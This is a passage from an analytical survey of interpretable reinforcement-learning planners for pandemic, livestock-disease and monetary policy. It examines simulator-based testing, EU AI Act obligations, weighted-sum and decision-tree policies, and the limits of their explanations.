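The comparison with medicine is weakest on the number of trials. Suppose that a treatment has not failed once in $n$ independent trials. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the highest failure rate compatible with that record is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Seeing no failures in 1,000 patients rules out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, but seeing no failure in one country rules out only rates above 95 per cent. The country also has no control group, so nobody can say what would have happened under a different planner. The next epidemic may also involve a different virus.

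Governments can still test some measures properly. In the late 1990s, Mexico introduced cash payments in randomly chosen villages first, which let researchers compare them with villages still waiting. During the pandemic, researchers in Bangladesh ran a randomised trial in 600 villages to test free masks and encouragement to wear them. Both trials tested a fixed intervention, whereas a planner adjusts a whole set of measures over months. Comparing regions would be a poor test of that, because people carry infections across their borders.

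So evidence from outcomes can't support a learned lockdown policy as firmly as it supports aspirin. An explanation may not make up the difference, because it would describe how the policy works in the simulation, and the simulation might be wrong. The example of the heart drugs is even more worrying here, because there would be no trial to correct a convincing mistake.

An explanation can help in a more limited way, by showing which assumptions a planner depends on. Nobody can test in advance whether the planner will handle the next epidemic well. But if an official learns that it depends on people obeying restrictions in the tenth week, or on school closures halving contacts between children, researchers can look for evidence on each assumption. This seems the best answer to London's argument for national measures, and it is a reason to prefer explanations that identify assumptions over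 those that only list which inputs mattered.

### Can a black-box policy be tested?

Anyone with the network and the simulator can analyze and test a black-box policy by running it in the simulator, changing its inputs and seeing how its output responds. Custode and Iacca go further than Rudin and write that such policies "cannot be analyzed, nor tested", which is wrong if taken literally. Kompella and colleagues tested their planner in 30 simulated epidemics. If it had failed in none of them, by whatever standard of failure an analyst chose, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent by the formula above. At the speed they reported, a 120-day epidemic in the town of 1,000 takes 72 seconds to simulate, so an analyst could run 1,000 epidemics in 20 hours on one processor core and, if the planner failed in none, lower that limit to 0.3 per cent.

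Custode and Iacca could not test the earlier planner, but only because its network was not public. They could not have tested an unpublished decision tree either.

They also make the narrower claim that nobody can formally specify how such a model behaves because nobody can inspect it. This is more plausible for large networks. Gross and colleagues exhaustively checked their taxi networks, but only on a toy problem. A reader can list every response of a small decision tree in a few minutes, including its responses to situations the simulator never produces.

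More seriously, all of this testing takes place inside the simulator. Analysts can vary its settings, as Trott and colleagues did when they tested their policies with infection rates set too high or too low, but they can vary only what the modellers included. Interpretable policies have the same limitation. Custode and Iacca scored their decision trees in PandemicSimulator and acknowledge that someone would still have to assess whether the results apply to the real world.

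### Does the EU AI Act cover a planner?

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Belfrage and colleagues were unsure whether the Act covers ABMs. It defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. When an ABM supports policymaking, an analyst usually supervises the run and interprets the results, so the model may not have the autonomy the Act requires.

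The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) remove much of this doubt for learned policies. The Commission includes RL among the techniques that make software an AI system. It also considers a system autonomous enough if a person supplies the inputs but does not control or exactly specify the output. Software that only executes human-written rules falls outside the definition. On this reading, a trained planner is an AI system, while an ABM whose agents all follow hand-written rules probably is not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which probably covers the planners described so far.

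Even outside research, the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The demanding rules apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists most of the relevant uses, such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. In the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the entry on public benefits concerns whether an individual is eligible. The law firm Freshfields finds a similar pattern across the draft's examples, in which AI is high-risk when it materially influences decisions affecting individuals. Involving a human does not by itself exempt the system. The draft was open for comment until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

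Annex III has no entry for national lockdown levels or tax schedules, which apply to whole populations, so the Act does not seem to treat a planner that recommends them as high-risk. A planner that decided which households receive a subsidy could count as high-risk under the entry on benefits.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems intended for public authorities comply. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were preparing for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A ministry that used a planner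 today would mainly have to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that Regulation 2026/1744 softened in July 2026.

Belfrage and colleagues advise modellers to assume that the Act will apply to every ABM used in policymaking. This advice now looks more cautious than the law requires, but the documentation they recommend would still be useful.

### Duties to document and duties to explain

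An explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision, which may not be clear from documentation of how modellers built and tested a system. Kompella and colleagues documented a good deal, including the reward, the stages and many of the simulator's settings, but a reader still cannot tell from these why their planner would tighten restrictions on a given day.

The AI Act treats documenting a system separately from explaining a decision to the person it affects. For high-risk systems, the provider will have to write technical documentation and give users enough information to interpret the output. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the person affected can ask for the main elements of the decision and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". An authority might satisfy this by stating that it followed the system's recommendation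 and naming the figures it considered, without saying why the network preferred that option. The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk classification on which this right depends, though not Article 86 itself, so probably nobody can use the right before December 2027.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people some right to an explanation of decisions that a computer makes about them without meaningful human involvement. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 of the EU AI Act matters only where the GDPR does not provide such a right. The GDPR right does not cover a national lockdown order that a minister signs after reading a planner's recommendation.

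In the UK, the main guidance on government modelling is the Aqua Book. The Treasury published it in 2015, after errors in the Department for Transport's analysis had forced the government to cancel the award of a major rail franchise. Under the 2015 edition, analysis should be repeatable, independent, objective, realistic, robust and clear about uncertainty. The book separates the commissioner who requests the analysis from the analyst who carries it out and the assurer who checks that the analyst has tested it properly. The amount of checking should depend on the stakes, which would be high for a lockdown. A department could meet all of this without explaining the move on day 40, by recording its assumptions, comparing the simulator with real data and having an independent team repeat the training.

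| Rule | What it calls for | Status in December 2026 | Applies to a planner's national measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, staff knowledge of AI | Support for training | In force | Probably |
| AI Act, high-risk requirements | Documentation and information for users | From 2 December 2027 | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation to an affected person | Probably no effect before 2 December 2027 | Probably not |
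| GDPR | Explanation of an automated decision about a person | In force | Probably not |
| Aqua Book | Documentation and independent checks | UK guidance, 2015 edition | Yes |

Public law may require a government to give reasons for a lockdown, whether or not it used a model. EU institutions, for example, must state the reasons for their legal acts under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Courts that review restrictions on people's rights commonly ask whether the measure was necessary and whether a milder one would have worked. To answer these questions, a government would do better to compare what the simulation predicts under the chosen measure and under a milder one than to cite a high simulated reward, which addresses neither question. It would also have to defend the simulation.

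## Policies written as weighted sums

A minister could explain a lockdown more easily if the learned policy behind it were a short formula. One of the simplest formulas multiplies each observation by a weight and adds up the results. Trott and colleagues chose this form, which they call log-linear, for their simulated US states so that people could read the learned policy. The formula is easy to follow, but readers can read too much into its individual weights.

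### From weights to probabilities

Each simulated governor chooses one of ten stringency levels, from the loosest restrictions to the tightest. The policy gives every level a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For state $i$, the probability of choosing level $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_k o_k W_{kj} + b_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{10} \exp\left(\sum_k o_k W_{km} + b_{im}\right)}.$$

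Here $o_k$ is an observation, such as the share of the population infected, and $W_{kj}$ is the weight linking that observation to level $j$. The bias $b_{ij}$ is state $i$'s preference for that level whatever the observations are. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. All states share the same weights, but each has its own biases.

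Suppose there are only three levels and one observation, the percentage of people infected. The weights and biases in this table are invented.

| Level | Weight | Bias | Score at 1% infected | Probability | Score at 2% infected | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 1 | 0 | 33% | −1 | 9% |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0 | 24% |
| Strict | 1 | −1 | 0 | 33% | 1 | 67% |

When infections double, the chance of strict measures rises from one in three to two in three. The moderate level has a weight of zero, but its probability falls to 24 per cent because the strict level's score is now higher. Its probability would also be 24 per cent with no infections, so it rises and then falls as the epidemic grows. A reader could not tell this from the weight alone.

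Adding 5 to all three weights would not change the policy, because the top and bottom of the fraction would grow by the same factor. The lenient level's weight would then be +4, and a hasty reader might conclude that infections encourage leniency. Only differences between levels matter. For any two levels $j$ and $m$,

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{im}} = \sum_k o_k\,(W_{kj} - W_{km}) + (b_{ij} - b_{im}).$$

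The left-hand side is the log-odds of level $j$ against level $m$. In the example, the strict weight exceeds the lenient one by 2, so each extra percentage point of infections multiplies the odds of strict against lenient measures by $e^2$, or about 7.4. This factor is the same however many people are already infected.

The formula gives only the chance of choosing each level. If the minister asks why the governor chose strict measures with 2 per cent infected, the answer is that strict measures had a 67 per cent chance. The same policy would choose lenient measures in 9 per cent of identical situations.

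### Fifty-one governors and a federal planner

The simulation has a governor for each of the 50 states and for Washington, D.C., plus a federal planner that sets direct payments to residents. Its agents are regions, not individual people, and a compartmental model within each region counts how many residents are susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated. Infections never cross a state border. The results therefore apply to models such as PandemicSimulator only by analogy.

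Stricter measures raise unemployment. They also reduce transmission 29 days later, the delay at which Trott and colleagues found the strongest correlation in the data. About one in 14 infected people recovers each day, and the model counts 2 per cent of the recovered as deaths. Vaccination starts on 12 January 2021 and gives full immunity. A governor can change the stringency level at most once every 28 days, so on many days a state's level reflects this rule rather than the weights. Every 90 days, the planner sets its payments at between nothing and about $55 per person per day.

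Each government tries to maximise its own measure of social welfare,

$$F_i = \alpha_i H_i + (1 - \alpha_i) E_i.$$

The health index $H_i$ falls with deaths. The economic index $E_i$ rises with output, and a lost dollar lowers it more when output is already low. Keeping everything open scores 0 for health and 1 for the economy, and closing everything scores 1 for health and 0 for the economy. Federal payments count as output for the state that receives them, so they reduce the economic loss from strict measures and give governors a reason to impose them. At the federal level, each dollar of these payments costs at least as much as it adds.

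The priority $\alpha_i$ sets the weight given to health. Trott and colleagues inferred it from what each government did in 2020, assuming that the government had struck the best balance by its own standards. This let them judge the real measures by the priorities those measures seemed to reflect, though the inference depends heavily on the assumed form of the trade-off.

The researchers fitted the simulation to data on restrictions, deaths and unemployment up to November 2020, used December for tuning, and kept 2021 for testing. With the real restrictions as input, it captured the following shares of the variance:

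| Period | Unemployment | Deaths, adjusted for population |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 80% | 39% |
| 2021 | 54% | 35% |

Trott and colleagues consider this a good fit to real-world trends, but the model leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in deaths unexplained, and the health index measures only deaths.

### A 4.7 per cent gain in simulation

Trott and colleagues trained the policies ten times with different seeds and compared them with the real measures in the same simulation, from 22 March 2020 to 30 April 2021. The learned policies were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner. Average unemployment was higher, but considerably fewer simulated people died. Federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher than under the real measures, and welfare improved in 33 of the 51 states.

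The federal planner paid out $35 billion on average, while the real payments were $630 billion. This saving contributed to the federal gain but also explains why the states did worse, since they benefit from every payment. When the researchers quadrupled the federal government's priority for health relative to the economy, the planner paid out an average of $4.4 trillion to encourage strictness, and the states' welfare rose considerably.

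These figures are poor evidence that the real payments were too generous. The simulation treats everyone in a state alike, so payments cannot lift particular households out of poverty. They are useful to the federal government only for changing what governors do.

The learned policies also benefited from data that no government had in March 2020. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the policies in a simulator fitted to data from the whole year. The comparison includes no neural network, so it doesn't show how much performance, if any, the researchers gave up by using a readable formula.

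### What the weights revealed

Most of the weights match common sense. The governors' policy favours stricter levels as the numbers of susceptible and infected people rise, and looser ones as more people recover or receive vaccines. The biases show which states lean towards stricter levels regardless of conditions.

The weights unexpectedly shifted the policy strongly towards looser restrictions as the days passed, whatever was happening in the epidemic. Trott and colleagues note that the date may be a less meaningful reason for a measure than health or economic figures, and that a practitioner might train the policy to rely on it less or not at all. The readable form succeeded here because it revealed that the policy used elapsed time, which the paper's own list of the governors' observations leaves out.

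The weights do not show why the clock was useful. Every training epidemic begins on the same date and receives vaccines on the same date, so the day number predicts much of what will happen next. The clock may also be useful because every training episode ends after 540 days. Restrictions take 29 days to affect transmission, so those imposed in the last 29 days raise unemployment without preventing any infections before the episode ends. A governor with a clock can learn to relax restrictions before then. Doing so for this reason would be a serious mistake in a real epidemic, which has no fixed end date.

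Removing the clock might not solve the problem. From 12 January 2021, the simulation vaccinates 0.3 per cent of the population every day in every state. The vaccinated share therefore also tracks the date, and a strong response to it may partly be a response to the date. To separate the two, a researcher would have to vary the start and speed of vaccination during training.

Weighted sums also become harder to read as they grow. Apart from the state's identity, the paper lists ten observations for each governor, which gives about 100 shared weights. The federal planner uses a similar formula, but it receives the same kinds of information for all 51 states at once and chooses among 20 payment levels, which gives roughly 10,000 weights. That is too many for anyone to understand by reading them, even though each one works in the same simple way.

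### Different weights, same policy

Even the governors' weights are less informative than they look, because some of the observations are redundant. The paper lists the susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated shares of a state's population among the inputs, and these four shares always add up to one because everyone belongs to one of the groups. The next table gives two invented sets of numbers for the log-odds of strict against lenient measures. Each number is a difference between two weights, except the constant, which is a difference between two biases.

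| Input | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible share | 1 | 4 |
| Infected share | 5 | 8 |
| Recovered share | −3 | 0 |
| Vaccinated share | −3 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | −3 |

Version B adds 3 to each of the four weights and subtracts 3 from the constant. Because the shares add up to one, these changes cancel out and both versions always give the same probabilities. Yet a reader would conclude from version A that the policy responds to recovery and vaccination, and from version B that it ignores both. Using head counts instead of shares would not help, because each state has a fixed population and its own biases, which can offset the change in weights.

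Deaths are also redundant, because in this simulation they always equal 2 per cent of the number recovered. Adding 50 to the weight on deaths and subtracting 1 from the weight on recoveries therefore leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Training produces one of these equivalent sets of weights, but which one can depend on details such as the starting weights.

This may be why Trott and colleagues name different inputs as important in different parts of their paper. In the abstract, they write that good policies respond strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates. When they discuss explainability in general, they instead mention rises in infection rates, and when they analyze the weights, they add the number of susceptible people and elapsed time. These descriptions may all fit the same policy, and the weights alone can't show which input matters most.

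The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much its input influences the policy. In version A, infections have the largest weight, but a rise of two percentage points adds only 0.1 to the log-odds, while a fall of 30 points in the susceptible share subtracts 0.3. Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs, account for how much each input varies, but the redundancy would still affect them if they were calculated directly from these weights.

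A reader can avoid much of this trouble by asking what happens when people move from one group to another. If 10 per cent of the population moves from susceptible to vaccinated, the log-odds of strict measures fall by 0.4 in both versions, which reduces the odds by about a third. This question is also more natural, because nobody in the simulation can join one group without leaving another.

Another problem is that the published weights are averages over the ten training runs. Averaging is more defensible here than for a neural network, because the average of several log-linear policies is itself a log-linear policy. But the averaged policy is not one of the ten that produced the 4.7 per cent gain, and averaging can hide disagreement between runs. If elapsed time had a weight of +3 in half the runs and −3 in the rest, the average would be zero. This seems worth checking, because the sign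 of an effect changed between training runs in the *Why2Speak* experiments. More training runs should be feasible, since *Enabling High Data Throughput Reinforcement Learning on GPUs* (2024) reports that the same COVID-19 simulation can run in about a thousand parallel copies on one graphics processor with little loss of efficiency.

### Errors in the simulator

To test whether the gains depended on precise calibration, Trott and colleagues varied how strongly unemployment and transmission responded to restrictions, without retraining the policies. They multiplied the unemployment response by 0.5 to 1.5 and the transmission response by 0.85 to 1.15. The learned policies still beat the real measures in most combinations, and lost their advantage only when both responses changed a great deal.

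The range for transmission is narrow for a model that explains only about a third of the variation in deaths. The test also keeps the simulation's structure fixed, including two assumptions that can't be seen in the weights: infections stay within state borders, and a given level of restrictions always has the same effect on transmission, even after a long lockdown. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that people may comply less over time, but say they lacked the data to model this.

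The researchers call the study a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies in the real world. Salesforce, the software company behind the study, goes further in its statement *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, which rules out using the simulation to inform or evaluate real policies. The company had commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that a simulation's "veneer of precision and objectivity" could lead officials to rely on it too much. It also warned that a government could adjust the settings until the simulation supported a decision it had already made. In response, Salesforce removed interactive controls from the public demonstration and asked anyone who wanted the code to give their name, state their intended use and accept a code of conduct.

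### Linear rules for interest rates

Central banks offer a better test of what a readable formula costs, although the simulated economies in the following studies are not agent-based. In 1993 the economist John Taylor showed that a weighted sum described US interest rates quite well:

$$\text{interest rate} = 1 + 1.5 \times \text{inflation} + 0.5 \times \text{output gap}.$$

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its potential. Each coefficient has a definite meaning because the policy has only two inputs, neither of which determines the other, and produces a single number.

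In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) trained rules of the same form in two simulated economies, one made of linear equations and the other of small neural networks. Both were fitted to US data from 1987 to 2007. The last column shows what each rule prescribes when inflation is 3 per cent and output is 1 per cent below potential.

| Rule | Constant | Inflation | Output gap | Interest rate |
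|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| Learned in the linear economy | 1.14 | 2.54 | 0.42 | 8.3% |
| Learned in the neural-network economy | 0.86 | 1.35 | 0.78 | 4.1% |

The two learned rules differ by more than four percentage points, although they had the same objective and the economies came from the same data. A central banker can see at once that the rules differ mainly in how strongly they respond to inflation, and can ask which economy is more realistic. An official would want an explanation to expose this sort of dependence on a simulator, but here only comparing rules learned in two simulators revealed it.

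Hinterlang and Tänzer also trained neural-network rules in the neural-network economy. They measured each rule's loss by averaging the squared deviations of inflation from 2 per cent and of output from its potential. The best linear rule had a loss of 1.18 and the best neural rule 1.04, compared with 1.91 for what actually happened. They concede that neural rules are harder to communicate, and that a central bank would have to weigh the improvement against transparency.

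Hinterlang and Tänzer then tested the linear rules in 11 other economic models. On average, the linear rule that had performed best in the original economy stabilised inflation and output about 11 per cent worse than Taylor's rule. A linear rule that also used the previous quarter's figures did 19 per cent better than Taylor's. They left out the neural rules because handling them in these models would have required more complicated methods. The study therefore does not show whether the neural rule's advantage would hold in other economies.

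Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared a policy of the same log-linear type as the governors' with a neural network. The average scores were −685 for the log-linear policy, −681 for the network and −683 for Taylor's rule. These differences are too small to rank the three, because the results varied so much over at most 200 test episodes that each average is uncertain by 30 points or more. The best score, −615, came from a method that stores a value for each of 1,512 combinations of economic conditions. Never changing the interest rate scored −715, so the test does not separate good policies from bad ones very well. The simulated economy was also linear, so the network's flexibility could offer little advantage.

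A weighted sum does worse when the right response changes with conditions. *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) simulates an economy in which people lose confidence in the central bank's target as inflation moves away from it. In a simplified version with a known best rule, the ideal response to an extra point of inflation is zero at the target and rises to 3.5 far from it. A linear rule has to use the same number at every level of inflation, but a Taylor rule with a coefficient of 1.5 missed the inflation target by only 2.7 per cent more than the ideal rule. A neural network came within 0.2 per cent of the ideal. In a richer version, where interest rates also could not fall below zero, the network reduced losses by 10 to 50 per cent compared with standard Taylor rules. Those rules had conventional coefficients, so a linear rule tuned to the same economy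 might have achieved some of the gain.

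## Decision trees, thresholds and two-variable maps

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the observations, such as whether the hospital is full. Each route through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds an action, and a small tree is easy to trace by hand. Unlike a weighted sum, which gives each observation a fixed weight, a tree can let the effect of one observation depend on the others.

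Decision trees are harder to train. A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, each of which slightly changes its output. A small change to a threshold in a tree usually has no effect, but occasionally it sends some situations down another branch and changes the output abruptly. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes a way to optimise tree policies, notes that this rules out straightforward training by gradients, the method used to train neural networks.

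### Evolving a tree in PandemicSimulator

Custode and Iacca avoided this by using simulated evolution to write the questions and Q-learning to fill in the actions. A candidate tree begins as a list of whole numbers between 0 and 4,000. A program reads the list in order and uses each number to select an option, such as which of the twelve observations to test, whether to test if it is above or below a threshold, and what the threshold is. At the end of each branch, an even number leaves an empty leaf and an odd number adds another question.

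The tree then governs ten simulated epidemics of 100 days each. Every leaf starts with a random value between −1 and 1 for each of the five stages of restrictions. On most days the planner applies the stage with the highest value in the leaf it reaches, and 5 per cent of the time it tries one at random. If stage $a$ in leaf $\ell$ earns reward $r$ and the next observations lead to leaf $\ell'$, the value changes as follows:

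$$Q(\ell,a) \leftarrow Q(\ell,a) + 0.001\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\ell',a') - Q(\ell,a)\right].$$

Each generation has 45 trees. To choose a parent, the program compares two trees and takes the better one. It then changes about a tenth of the numbers in the parent's list, and the child replaces the parent only if it scores strictly higher. Custode and Iacca left out crossover, which mixes the lists of two parents, because it produced children too different from either parent. Over 50 generations, a run simulates about 22,500 epidemics. Custode and Iacca made ten runs with different seeds.

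The Q-learning step may have less effect than it seems to. Each update moves a value only a thousandth of the way towards its new estimate, and ten epidemics allow only 1,000 updates, shared across all the leaves and stages. Even if one value received all 1,000, its random starting point would still carry 37 per cent of the weight. Selection among many trees with different random values probably finds some of the good actions.

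### Ten runs, ten trees

To measure how hard a tree is to read, Custode and Iacca used a score that earlier researchers had developed for mathematical formulas:

$$M = 0.2\,\ell + 0.5\,n_o + 3.4\,n_{nao} + 4.5\,n_{naoc}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_{nao}$ the number of operations that are not arithmetic, such as "if" and "greater than", and $n_{naoc}$ the longest chain of these. A higher score means a less readable tree. These scores are all multiples of 17.8, and the best tree, which has two questions, scores 35.6, so each question seems to add 17.8. The numbers after ± show how much the test scores varied.

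| Seed | Complexity | Questions | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4 | 3 | −1.39 | −2.43 ± 1.71 |
| 1 | 17.8 | 1 | −2.07 | −1.45 ± 1.36 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 2 | −1.48 | −1.47 ± 1.36 |
| 3 | 35.6 | 2 | −2.04 | −1.11 ± 0.32 |
| 4 | 53.4 | 3 | −2.07 | −2.31 ± 1.94 |
| 5 | 35.6 | 2 | −1.99 | −1.45 ± 1.34 |
| 6 | 53.4 | 3 | −2.06 | −2.24 ± 1.43 |
| 7 | 53.4 | 3 | −1.97 | −1.46 ± 1.37 |
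| 8 | 17.8 | 1 | −1.63 | −1.45 ± 1.36 |
| 9 | 53.4 | 3 | −1.48 | −1.36 ± 0.90 |

Adding questions to the trees improved the results little. Five of the runs ended between −1.45 and −1.47, with trees of one, two or three questions, and the three trees with the worst test scores all have three questions.

The training scores do not predict the test scores well. Seed 0 produced the best tree in training and the worst in the test, perhaps because the program scored it on an easy set of epidemics during training. Custode and Iacca singled out the tree from seed 3 because it had the best test score, but that score probably overstates how well the tree performs. The average over all ten trees, −1.67, is a fairer estimate of how well the method performs.

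### Does the best tree ever reopen the town?

The tree from seed 3 amounts to three rules:

- If more than 90 per cent of the town has never been infected and there is no known infection, apply stage 0.
- If more than 90 per cent has never been infected and there is at least one known infection, apply stage 3.
- If 90 per cent or less has never been infected, apply stage 2.

Suppose the first positive test comes on day 6. The town has had no restrictions until then, and the tree moves it straight to stage 3, with the school closed. If the virus spreads anyway and the hundredth resident tests positive on day 40, the tree relaxes restrictions to stage 2. Custode and Iacca read this as a strong response to the first wave, followed by slightly looser restrictions to prevent further waves.

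Now suppose that stage 3 works and the virus dies out on day 30, after 40 known infections. Custode and Iacca define the known-infections input as the number of people infected since the simulation began, so it never falls. They label the other input a daily count of people who have not caught the virus, but according to a footnote, the simulator always returns the running total, which never rises. By these definitions, the tree can never return to stage 0 after the first known case. The town stays at stage 3 until the simulation ends, even though the tree loosens restrictions for the town that failed to contain the virus.

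A false alarm would have the same effect. In a town with no virus, the simulator's routine tests would produce about two false positives in 100 days. The chance of at least one, which would make stage 3 permanent, is about 86 per cent.

However, the tree's reported score does not fit this reading. Under Custode and Iacca's published reward formula, 100 days would lower the score by about 4.6 at stage 3 and 2.5 at stage 2. A total of −1.11 corresponds to only 24 days at stage 3, so the town must have spent most of the test without restrictions, or else the test epidemics were shorter than 100 days. Perhaps the software counts people who are infected now, in which case the tree follows a sensible rule and reopens the town once the known infections reach zero. Or perhaps the runs stopped when the virus died out, since Kompella and colleagues describe their simulator as running for as long as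 the infection remains active. In that case, the tree would never end the lockdown. Before using even this very small tree, an official would need to see a log of the stage on each day to tell which explanation is right.

Readers could also mistake a limit of the method for a finding about the value of acting early. The tree closes the school at the very first case, but for ten of the twelve observations the only thresholds available were 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. If 0.9 stands for 90 per cent of the town, the lowest threshold above zero is 100 people, so the evolutionary search could produce a tree that reacts to the first infection or the hundred-and-first, but not to the twentieth. The same steps make the count of critically ill patients almost useless in a town with ten hospital places, although a separate input shows whether the hospital is full.

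The tree shows exactly which observation led to a measure, which was the minister's question, but it does not show what the measure was for. Custode and Iacca offer their account of the second-wave restrictions only as a hypothesis. The tree does point to an assumption worth checking, that the virus will not be reintroduced once it is eliminated. Kompella and colleagues write that the ideal response to a new disease is to stop all non-essential contact until the last patient recovers, and that the window for doing this cheaply is very small. A tree that reacts to the first case seems to use that window. In the simulator, a few residents carry the virus on the first day, and the published description mentions no later arrivals from outside. If there are none, eliminating the virus once would be enough, which is unlikely to be true of a real town that people travel to from elsewhere.

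### The comparison with the neural network

Custode and Iacca conclude that their trees perform significantly better than deep learning. But they tested significance only against the hand-written rules, not against the neural network, and they estimated the network's total of about −5 from a plot.

The two planners also faced different conditions. If all of the −5 came from restrictions, the milder formula in Custode and Iacca's paper would turn it into about −3.6. Kompella and colleagues' planner could act only after five people were infected and then needed three days to reach stage 3, whereas the tree can go straight to that stage. That delay matters a good deal when infections are growing exponentially. The tree's lead may therefore come mostly from its wider choice of actions, which a neural network could also have been given.

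### Two ways to simplify a foot-and-mouth policy

A policy also becomes easier to read if it receives fewer observations. In *Context matters*, Probert, Lakkur and colleagues (2019) tried this with a model of foot-and-mouth, a viral livestock disease, based on the 2001 outbreak in the UK. The agents are farms, which make no decisions. The virus spreads more easily between farms that are large or close together.

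In their first study, the planner could cull the animals on one of 30 farms each day. It earned points for the cattle still alive at the end, lost 100 for each farm culled, and lost 500 each time the outbreak flared up again because it had stopped too early. In principle, a table could hold the value of every action in every situation. With three possible conditions for each farm, the table would need

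$$3^{30} \times 30 \approx 6.2 \times 10^{15}$$

cells. A computer that filled in a million of them every second would take almost 200 years.

Probert and colleagues instead trained a deep Q-network that took an image of the farm map as input. After 10,000 practice outbreaks, it did better on average than culling farms at random, culling only infected farms, or ring culling, which removes the farms nearest to an infected one. The researchers could not interpret the network directly, so they ran it through 2,000 more outbreaks and recorded which healthy farms it culled. These farms tended to be large and close to the first infected farms.

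On a map with two clusters of farms linked by a pair of farms, the network learned to cull the linking pair, which kept the virus out of the second cluster. In 1,744 of the 2,000 outbreaks, it culled at least one of the pair while that farm was still healthy. A vet could take a useful rule of thumb from this, but the rule only summarizes what the network usually does, so it cannot replace the network on any particular day. With 120 farms, the policy learned in two weeks of training was no better than culling only the infected farms.

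For the second study, Probert and colleagues reduced the observation to two variables before training: the number of infected farms and the area of the outbreak. The landscape had 4,001 farms with 500 cattle each. The virus spread unnoticed for 12 days, and officials then culled infected farms for seven days. The planner then decided once whether to cull or vaccinate the animals on all farms within 3 km of a known infection. After 100,000 simulated outbreaks, the researchers could draw the whole policy as a map, with one variable on each axis and a colour showing the better action at each point.

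Whether vaccination or culling was best also depended heavily on a third variable, the limit on undisposed carcasses. The model stops further culling when this limit is reached, to prevent a build-up of dead animals. Vaccination was best almost everywhere on the map when the limit was 12,000 or less, and culling was best almost everywhere when it was 18,000 or more. The number of farms and the area mattered much only when the limit was between these values. The researchers contradict themselves when describing this middle range. They write that culling suits outbreaks with few infected farms for their area, but they call these outbreaks densely clustered when they are in fact sparse. The map is therefore a better source than this description for anyone who wants to apply the rule.

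### Why the gain disappeared

Choosing by the map shortened outbreaks by an average of 2.6 days compared with always culling or always vaccinating, with an interquartile range of zero to four days. The average is small partly because outbreaks where the choice matters most are rare.

Every outbreak in training began on the same four farms. When Probert and colleagues started outbreaks on random farms, the map did no better than the fixed strategies.

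A theoretical result from another field may explain this. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) studied trees for deciding which COVID-19 patients should receive a ventilator when ventilators are scarce. Their model follows the health of one patient at a time and is not agent-based. If a policy can respond separately to every state, some policy is always best from any starting point. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that this does not hold for trees, because the best tree can depend on where the process starts and even on what happened earlier.

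The reason is that a leaf assigns one action to situations that may differ. Two kinds of outbreak might look the same on the map and have equally large stakes, with culling better for one and vaccination better for the other. If four out of five outbreaks at that point are of the first kind, culling is the best single action. If a different starting place reverses the proportions, vaccination becomes the best action at the same point. Every training outbreak for Probert and colleagues' map included the same four farms, so the proportions behind each point reflected that one neighbourhood. A policy that received the positions of all 4,001 farms could in principle distinguish the two kinds, but it would have too many inputs to draw as a map.

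Training on random starting points would be a remedy, but the resulting map would be a compromise across many neighbourhoods and might beat the fixed strategies by less than 2.6 days.

### A threshold for intensive care

The simplest readable rule applies a few thresholds to one observation. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) tests such a rule against a more flexible policy in a compartmental model of England. The model covers 300 days from August 2020, and every ten days the planner chooses between no intervention, mild closures, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown.

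The readable policy depends only on the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Three thresholds separate the four levels of restriction. If they were 200, 1,000 and 3,000 patients, for example, 1,500 patients would mean a partial lockdown. To find the thresholds, the researchers simulated the next 100 days under thousands of threshold combinations, testing each on 25 plausible versions of the epidemic, and kept the best combination. They updated the thresholds every ten days as new data arrived, so a government could announce its current thresholds but not promise to keep them.

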